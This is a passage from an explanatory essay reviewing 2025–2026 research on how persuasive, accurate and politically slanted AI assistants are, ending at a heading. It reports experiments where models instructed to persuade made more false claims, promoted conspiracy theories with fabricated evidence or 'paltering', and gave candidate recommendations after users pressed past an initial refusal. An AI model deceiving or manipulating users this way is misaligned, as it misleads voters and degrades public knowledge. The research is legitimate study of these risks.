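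Partisans can therefore accept corrections. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues similarly found that Trump supporters changed their views about fraud in the 2020 election when randomly assigned to see fact-checks. But a person can accept a correction without changing sides, because few people base their support for a politician on a single claim. Someone who votes for Trump because of his tax policy has little reason to stop when a fact-checker corrects Trump about something else.

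The French and American experiments are weaker evidence about newspapers and AI assistants than they may seem, because they measured support for a candidate rather than whether people would believe the candidate's next statement. People choose politicians largely for what they will do, but use AI assistants mostly for information and help. Being caught in an error could therefore reduce trust in an assistant more, as it did in the experiments with feedback.

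### Warnings about bias and persuasion

People can also become less open to an AI's arguments without catching it in an error. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and not to make up evidence.

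Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans in this group read about his donations to Democrats and saw him photographed with Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him photographed with Trump. Every detail was true, and the researchers made Altman look like an opponent to both parties by choosing which facts to show each one.

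The stronger message reduced persuasion by 28%, and the milder one by 23%. Among people who saw no message, 34% gave up their mistaken belief completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one. Conversation records suggest that people who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued back instead of ignoring ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had been told to be truthful and was arguing for the expert view, so their suspicion made them less likely to correct a mistake.

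A third message had no effect. It said that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, without saying in which direction, and advised people to treat them as helpful tools rather than the final word.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports more success with a general warning. The warning told people that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI then argued against most participants' views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Together, the warning and a more specific version reduced the change in opinion by about 48%.

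The general warning removed a large share of the AI's persuasive effect, but that effect was modest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and by 3.2 points in the other experiment, where the result was only borderline on its own. Telling people which side the AI would argue for worked no better than the general warning. Overall trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

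The difference between the two general messages may be that one described an accidental flaw and the other described an intention. Jones and colleagues had also told their participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. In the second experiment, those without feedback still followed the always-wrong adviser 89% of the time. People seem to respond little to being told that a source makes mistakes, and more to being told that it may be trying to manipulate them. No experiment has compared these messages directly, though, and the topics also differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants discussed factual questions about economics, while most of Orchinik and Rand's questions were about political attitudes.

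Neither kind of warning depends on how accurate the AI is. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether people who read their warning could tell good arguments from bad ones, and they suggest that future research should. Participants also read the warning just before a single conversation, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

### Which political claims ever give feedback

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict little bias in reports on the weather, sport and share prices, because the truth soon becomes known, and more bias in reports on foreign wars, tax policy and climate science. The same reasoning applies to the questions people ask AI assistants.

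A few political answers get quick and clear feedback. If an assistant gives the wrong address for a polling station, the user finds out on arriving there. If it says that a bill will pass on Thursday, the user can check by Friday. A forecast that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning is harder to judge, because a good forecaster's 70% favourites should still lose three times in ten.

Users can check claims about crime, unemployment or immigration against official figures, but most people will hear about those figures from a news outlet, which may also be slanted. Claims about what a policy will do are harder to check. If the economy grows after a tax cut, supporters will credit the tax cut and opponents will say it would have grown anyway. Nobody can observe how the country would have done under the candidate who lost, and no future event will settle whether a tax is fair.

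Omissions give audiences the least feedback. A CNN viewer who never heard about the Abraham Accords had no false statement to catch. If an assistant leaves out the best argument for one side, the user may never learn that it exists.

Assistants get far more feedback on practical tasks, where users can see whether the program runs or the cake rises. Someone whose assistant has been right about a hundred such tasks has good reason to trust it with the next one, and may also trust it on a question about immigration. Jones and colleagues found that trust carried over from one science question to another, but none of these experiments tested whether it carries over from practical tasks to questions about immigration.

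## When an AI argues a case, does the truth of its claims matter?

AI advisers were somewhat more persuasive on questions about billiard balls and probability when they argued for the right answer. The question of whether to raise the minimum wage has no right answer of that kind, but people argue about it with factual claims, which can be true or false. Researchers have run several large experiments in which an AI argues for one side of a political question, and in some of them they also checked the accuracy of its claims.

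These experiments test overt persuasion, meaning conversations devoted to changing someone's mind on an assigned topic. The participants had agreed to talk, so the results show how persuasive an AI can be once such a conversation begins, but not how often people have one.

### Arguing with facts

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, ranging from some small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Some descriptions of the study mistakenly give the number of responses as the number of people.

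Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, draw out the person's own views before arguing, or present a lot of facts and evidence. Models given the basic instruction moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, or 27% more. Appealing to moral values and drawing people out both worked less well than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers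 knew about each person added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and his colleagues attribute the result to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more. The average correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Because there were only eight instructions, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of all the conditions in the study, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

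Telling a model to use facts may change more than the number of claims it makes. For example, the model might also write longer replies or sound more confident. Another way to test the importance of facts is to forbid them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published on the same day.

Researchers had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants then said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

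| Election | Candidate the AI supported | Effect on share intending to vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares people whose AI supported the candidate with people whose AI supported the rival, so it also includes the votes the candidate lost among people whose AI supported the rival. The change from before to after a conversation was smaller. For example, Carney gained 5.0 points among people whose AI supported him.

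In Canada and Poland, some of the models had instructions not to use facts or evidence. Poilievre gained 7.2 points after conversations with an AI that could use facts and 2.5 points after conversations with one that couldn't. But the ban had no clear effect on how well the AI won votes for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. The evidence that facts matter for votes therefore comes mainly from one of the four candidates.

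A later experiment casts more doubt on the idea that telling an AI to use facts always helps it persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. The two issues were a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees state colleges charge residents. The models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On college fees, for example, a conversation raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

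Chen and his co-authors reused the British study's instruction about facts word for word. It made no clear difference on average across the models. The results for each model in the second of their two experiments, in November 2025, were as follows.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
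| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and in the first experiment both were under 1 point. The loss for GPT is more convincing, because an earlier model, GPT-4.1, also fell, from 17.1 points to 12.7.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those with more calls to action, such as asking the person to phone their state representative, were much more persuasive. GPT-5 made many of these appeals when its only instruction was to persuade.

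This analysis can't show that calls to action work. An AI may ask people to phone their representative only once they have started to agree, in which case the persuasion came first. The same problem could hide a benefit of evidence, if an AI gives the most figures to people who keep disagreeing with it. Chen and colleagues also point out a weakness in the Canadian and Polish experiments. Forbidding a model to use facts may make it argue worse in general.

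Facts seem to help many models persuade, but the benefit varies by model and is sometimes absent. The evidence linking information density to persuasion is strongest for models from early 2025, which are much less capable than today's.

### More claims, more errors

In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

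Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the AI's messages, and their scores correlated strongly with the automatic ones (0.84). But all 198 messages came from one model, and the researchers had picked them to range from very inaccurate to very accurate. Strong agreement is easier to get on such a mixture than on ordinary messages, most of which were fairly accurate. The cut-off is also generous, since a claim that scores 55 counts as accurate. And the procedure measures only claim accuracy, not overall accuracy.

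Telling the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. With other instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, and 78% of them were accurate. When told to use facts, it made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Other ways of increasing persuasion also reduced accuracy. In one method, a second AI chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen options. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

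The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the best model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average AI in the study. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average AI made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. People would therefore hear about 7 inaccurate claims from the more persuasive AI instead of 1, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of 5.

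A plausible explanation is that a model has a limited number of well-established facts about, say, rail fares. If it has to produce 25 of them in nine minutes, it starts to include claims it recalls imperfectly or invents. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. When the researchers trained open models to imitate the most successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and the models remained just as persuasive.

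In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, the AI models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the models had instructions to be truthful, as Nature Asia (2025) reports. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". The difference in accuracy could also reflect the arguments available for each candidate, or a fact-checking AI that judges one side more strictly.

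### Do false claims do the persuading?

The most persuasive conversations contained the most falsehoods. The falsehoods may have changed people's minds, or they may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation and have two pieces of evidence for it.

First, they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a conversation with 20 claims, that is half an extra false claim. Even if a true claim was worth 0.3 points and a false one twice as much, the instruction to fabricate would have added only 0.15 points, which is too little for an experiment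 of this size to detect.

The second piece of evidence compares all the different combinations of model, instruction and training. The researchers fitted an equation of this form:

change in opinion = a + b × (total claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Here b is the effect of one more accurate claim, and c is the additional effect if that claim is inaccurate instead. c was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, so they did not show that inaccurate claims had a larger effect than accurate ones when the total number of claims was held constant.

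If c is zero, false claims still persuade people, exactly as much as true ones do. Suppose that each claim moves opinion by 0.3 points and an AI makes 20 claims, 8 of them false. It moves opinion by 6 points, the same as it would with 20 true claims. But if it had to drop the 8 false claims and had no true ones to replace them, it would move opinion by only 3.6 points. Lying therefore gives an AI no advantage when there are plenty of true claims to make for its side, but it may give a large one when there aren't.

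Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarizes the research as showing that AIs are equally persuasive when telling the truth and when lying. That matches the estimate, but a comparison between conditions can't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned models and instructions, but not the number of false claims. Conditions with many false claims usually had many claims overall, so the effects of falsehood and quantity are hard to separate. The less accurate models may also have written better, which could have offset any persuasiveness they lost through errors. An estimate that isn't significantly above zero also doesn't rule out a true effect above zero.

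The election experiments are a rough test of whether inaccuracy affects persuasion, because the AI models supporting Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki were less accurate than their rivals. The right-wing candidate's AI was more persuasive in Canada and less persuasive in the United States and Poland, but all three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The candidates and their potential voters also differed in many other ways. A better test would have the same AI argue for the same conclusion, with and without permission to make things up.

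### When the conclusion is false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran similar experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false, so an AI arguing in favour was nearly always arguing for a false theory.

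In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o after removing nearly all its safeguards, and in the second they used the standard version. They allowed both versions to lie. In the third experiment, they instructed the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Change in belief, AI arguing for the theory | Change in belief, AI arguing against it | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
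|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the AI could lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. On average, true claims had no apparent advantage, unlike in the experiments on reasoning questions. However, very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

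Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% and hardly affected its ability to refute them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it did promote the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as when it could lie. By that figure, weaker arguments accounted for a little over half of the total reduction.

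The 64% may overestimate what an honest AI could achieve for any theory, because GPT-4o may have refused most often when the theory had the least truth in it. The three experiments also recruited participants separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to the truthful version.

In the British study, false claims gave the AI no special persuasive advantage, but here the AI was much less persuasive without them. The choice of topics probably explains the difference. There are true and relevant facts on both sides of a debate about rail fares or taxes, but few that support the idea that governments control people's behaviour with aircraft trails. The number of claims alone doesn't explain the result, because conversations averaged over both sides contained 12.6 relevant claims when the AI could lie and 12.0 when it had to be truthful. The true facts that an AI can find for a false theory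 are probably weaker evidence.

In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence, and the models that lied most were not the most persuasive.

| Model | Change in belief, AI told to argue for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

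Among the three models that usually followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory, the one that made the fewest false claims changed beliefs the most. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but three of the four developers had not done so.

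People didn't seem to notice that they were being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and as containing more new information. Invented facts have an advantage in novelty because nobody can have heard them before. Across all four experiments combined, however, the ratings favoured the AI that argued against the theories.

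Misled participants responded to correction. After the first experiment, the researchers told them that the AI had deceived them and had it rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. But this correction came within minutes, covered every false claim and included an admission of deceit, so it was far more thorough than the corrections people usually get.

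People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued in favour, that share rose by only about 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance. Some people who come to believe a false claim may therefore keep it to themselves, although nobody in the experiment actually published a post.

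Other trials confirm that AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released a review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs, which they plan to keep updating. Across nine trials, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which cites the review. The paper's own field test found a much smaller effect in everyday use.

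Costello and his colleagues' figure of 12.1 points looks more than twice as large, at 1.06 standard deviations, because their participants' first ratings were bunched near the middle of the scale. The participants had all chosen theories they were unsure about, and the standard deviation of their ratings was only about 11 points. If it had been 27 points, the same change would have been 0.45 standard deviations. The average from the nine trials also can't show whether truth has an advantage, because testing that requires the AI to argue the other side as well.

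### Misleading with true statements

The truthful version of GPT-4o still increased belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Some of that increase may be due to the 5.9% of its claims that were false. But even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations, belief rose by 5.1 points. In the second experiment, where the AI was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation.

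Costello and his co-authors call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An AI arguing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals could report that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that the US Army released test chemicals over American cities in the 1950s. Both statements would pass a fact-check. An AI meant to inform people would also explain that neither is evidence that the trails behind today's airliners are anything but condensation.

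Telling an AI to be truthful improves the accuracy of its individual claims much more than the accuracy of the overall picture it gives, because it can still choose which facts to include, as Fox News and CNN do. To test for this, researchers would have to tell the AI to give a fair picture, including the best evidence against its own side, but an AI that fully followed that instruction would no longer be arguing a case.

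### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

In the British study, facts worked better than stories or moral appeals, and personal tailoring added very little. Many people had feared that AI would persuade by flattery or by exploiting each user's psychological weaknesses. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that persuasion with facts is good. His view has merit because people who change their minds when they hear relevant facts are behaving sensibly, and other people can check and correct those facts. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that had to be truthful was also much better at refuting theories than at promoting them.

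The political scientist Lisa Argyle read the same two studies differently. In her *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, she sees "an extensive threat of misinformation". She argues that persuasion by argument serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A participant who hears 25 claims in nine minutes can't check them, and may be responding to the amount of evidence or how plausible it sounds. If so, whoever can produce the most plausible claims has the advantage, and an AI can produce them faster than any human opponent.

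The disagreement is largely about what happens outside the conversation. If people later hear the other side or see corrections, false claims should lose much of their influence while true ones keep theirs. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments support this. But the British researchers found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained a month later, and most people never learn which of an AI's claims were wrong.

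The evidence so far fits Argyle's view better when an AI has been told to persuade someone in a single conversation. People moved about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones, unless the AI's instructions or training kept it truthful. But every AI in these experiments had instructions to take a side. Most people who ask an assistant about the minimum wage haven't asked it to change their minds, and its answers may be more accurate and balanced when nobody has told it to persuade.

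## How accurate and how slanted are the political answers AI assistants give?

In 2026 several organisations asked AI assistants ordinary voters' questions without telling them to persuade anyone. On most measures, most answers were correct. But enough answers about how and where to vote were wrong that some people who relied on them could have lost their vote in the American midterm elections of 3 November.

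### Voting rules and candidates in the midterms

In the largest test, researchers entered common Google searches, word for word, into seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and state governor (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and in 5.9% the mistake could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

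Accuracy varied more by assistant than by question. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report errors or outdated facts in a third of Claude's answers about voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its programming interface (API), where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR investigation.

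For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* had six assistants write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every American county. In 48% of the guides, the assistant didn't say which congressional district the address was in. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named no district at all. Making fewer errors this way doesn't make an assistant more useful to someone who wants to know who is on the ballot.

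*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June 2026 test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The researchers asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official information. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mostly because answers left out more.

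Assistants were more likely to omit some details when the question was broad, so voters who didn't know to ask about a rule were less likely to get a full explanation of it. Utah asks people who vote by post to write four digits of an identity number on their ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the alternative. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those mentioned the signature check.

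The models were better at rejecting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions based on rumours about election fraud, the models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of their English answers and endorsed it in 1%. They did worse with vaguer worries than with specific stories that journalists had already investigated. For example, five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

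These error rates are probably higher than they would be for the country as a whole, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or past controversies. They also asked each question only once, and the same model sometimes gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

### What "45% of answers" means

The most widely quoted figure about AI and news is that 45% of AI assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. It comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and assessed 2,709 answers. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31%, with accuracy in 20% and with missing context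 in 14%.

The 45% figure counts answers with a significant problem on any of five criteria, most commonly sourcing. A true answer could fail because it cited no source or linked to the wrong page, so the figure does not mean that 45% of what assistants say about the news is false. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the others, which raised the overall figure a great deal. All four assistants were within a few points of one another on accuracy.

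The journalists judged whole answers, so the 20% for accuracy isn't a rate of false claims either. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About a third of such answers will contain an error, even though 98% of the claims are true. The study counted only significant problems, so the error rates for claims and answers are less closely related in practice, but a longer answer still has more chances to contain a significant error.

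The error rate also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants often relied on old information. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him at least once when asked who the Pope was, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

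The journalists collected these answers in May and June 2025, from models several generations behind today's. Assistants were already improving. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months, though the BBC changed some of its methods and used paid versions of some assistants in the first round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

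A newer study by the company Forum AI found worse results. It put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Much of the difference between these studies comes from what each one counted.

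| Test | Published | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | A clear factual error, any election question | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | September 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate (English) | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | September 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete (English) | 29% |
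| Forum AI | May 2026 | At least one factual error, election questions | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources, election questions | 90% |
| EBU and BBC | October 2025 | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| EBU and BBC | October 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% |

None of these figures directly measures overall accuracy. The EBU's criterion for context comes closest, because it covers whether a non-expert reader would get a complete answer that doesn't mislead. By that standard, 14% of answers had a serious problem.

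### Asking an assistant whom to vote for

Developers generally try to stop their assistants from recommending candidates. NPR tested five assistants on races in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five refused at first. But when the testers said they were in a hurry or asked again, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave the liberal voter and the conservative voter lists of candidates who matched their views, but gave the independent none. Gemini refused all three. OpenAI called the test unrepresentative because the testers set out to get a particular response.

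Real voters sometimes ask AI assistants for advice. *The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)* describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both reached the final round. The advice could have decided her vote, but a fact-checker couldn't have marked it true or false.

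Such requests are rare, appearing in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judges and ballot measures. Campaigns have clearer effects on ballot measures than on general elections between parties, so advice may also have more effect on ballot measures.

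The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched those of particular parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. They hardly ever recommended some other parties, even to voters who agreed with those parties on everything. The chatbots seem to have identified which side a voter was on and then picked the most prominent party on that side. If voters followed this advice, the two parties would gain votes from the others.

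People who receive bad advice may still feel well informed. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting (2025)*, people who tried a voting advice chatbot gave a median score of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. Those who already liked AI reported learning the most. These ratings don't measure whether what people learned was true.

### Slant that users notice

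In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked roughly 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

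Democrats agreed, so this is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. But people can see slant in an accurate answer and none in an inaccurate one. If the evidence clearly shows that a tariff raised prices, an assistant that reports this will seem biased to many of the tariff's supporters, while one that wrongly says economists are evenly divided may seem fair to everyone. An assistant that gives the wrong voter registration deadline has made a serious error with no political lean.

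Developers often measure slant by comparing an assistant's responses to mirror-image requests, such as one to argue for a tax cut and one to argue against it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its newest Claude models scored 99% on its test of even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes the site's own small test, in which two Claude models treated both sides alike in 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This method doesn't depend on how readers feel about the answers, but it doesn't check whether the answers are true, so two equally well-written essays would pass even if both contained made-up statistics.

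### Scattered errors and shared errors

Errors affect public opinion more when they are in the same direction. If a hundred newspapers each misjudge the government's record by about 5 points out of 100, some too kindly and some too harshly, independently of one another, their average will typically be wrong by about half a point (5 divided by the square root of 100). If all hundred took their judgement from one AI model that was wrong by 5 points, their average would also be wrong by 5 points.

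Errors that favor neither party still harm people. If wrong deadlines keep 500 supporters of each party from voting, the margin between the parties stays the same, but 1,000 people lose their vote.

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, for example, the best model in Ohio gave accurate and complete answers 83% of the time and the worst 30%, so a voter who compared assistants had a good chance of noticing a disagreement. In Arizona, no model did better than 70%, and the gap between best and worst was only 23 points. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the models there lacked the same up-to-date information.

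One Arizona question was about the deadline for voters to confirm their identity if officials can't match the signature on their ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the old rule of five business days after the election, which would have been Tuesday 10 November. The rule for 2026 was five calendar days, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November. Someone who checked ChatGPT's answer against Claude's could have become more confident in the wrong date.

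Different companies' models can share an error because they draw on the same websites. In October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found the firm's numbers in 869 answers about 15 races, and all seven AI products had repeated them. The assistants took the numbers from websites that collect polls, where the false figures appeared alongside real ones, and never cited Wedgewood's own site. In Georgia, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of the answers the researchers reviewed expressed doubt about the firm.

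*The New York Times* and other well-known organisations had also included Wedgewood in their collections, so the error wasn't unique to the assistants. The 869 answers were only about 0.6% of those the researchers had gathered. But the case shows how little it takes to put the same false number into every major assistant's answers. Schaul and Duncan traced one of ChatGPT's mistakes about a Georgia district to a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop".

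When many answers repeat an error from the same source, correcting that source can fix them. The Georgia site's owner corrected his page after the *Post* contacted him. OpenAI and Anthropic have both arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement. Using this information should reduce errors about deadlines, but if Democracy Works were wrong, both companies' assistants could repeat the mistake.

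### A slant that appeared overnight

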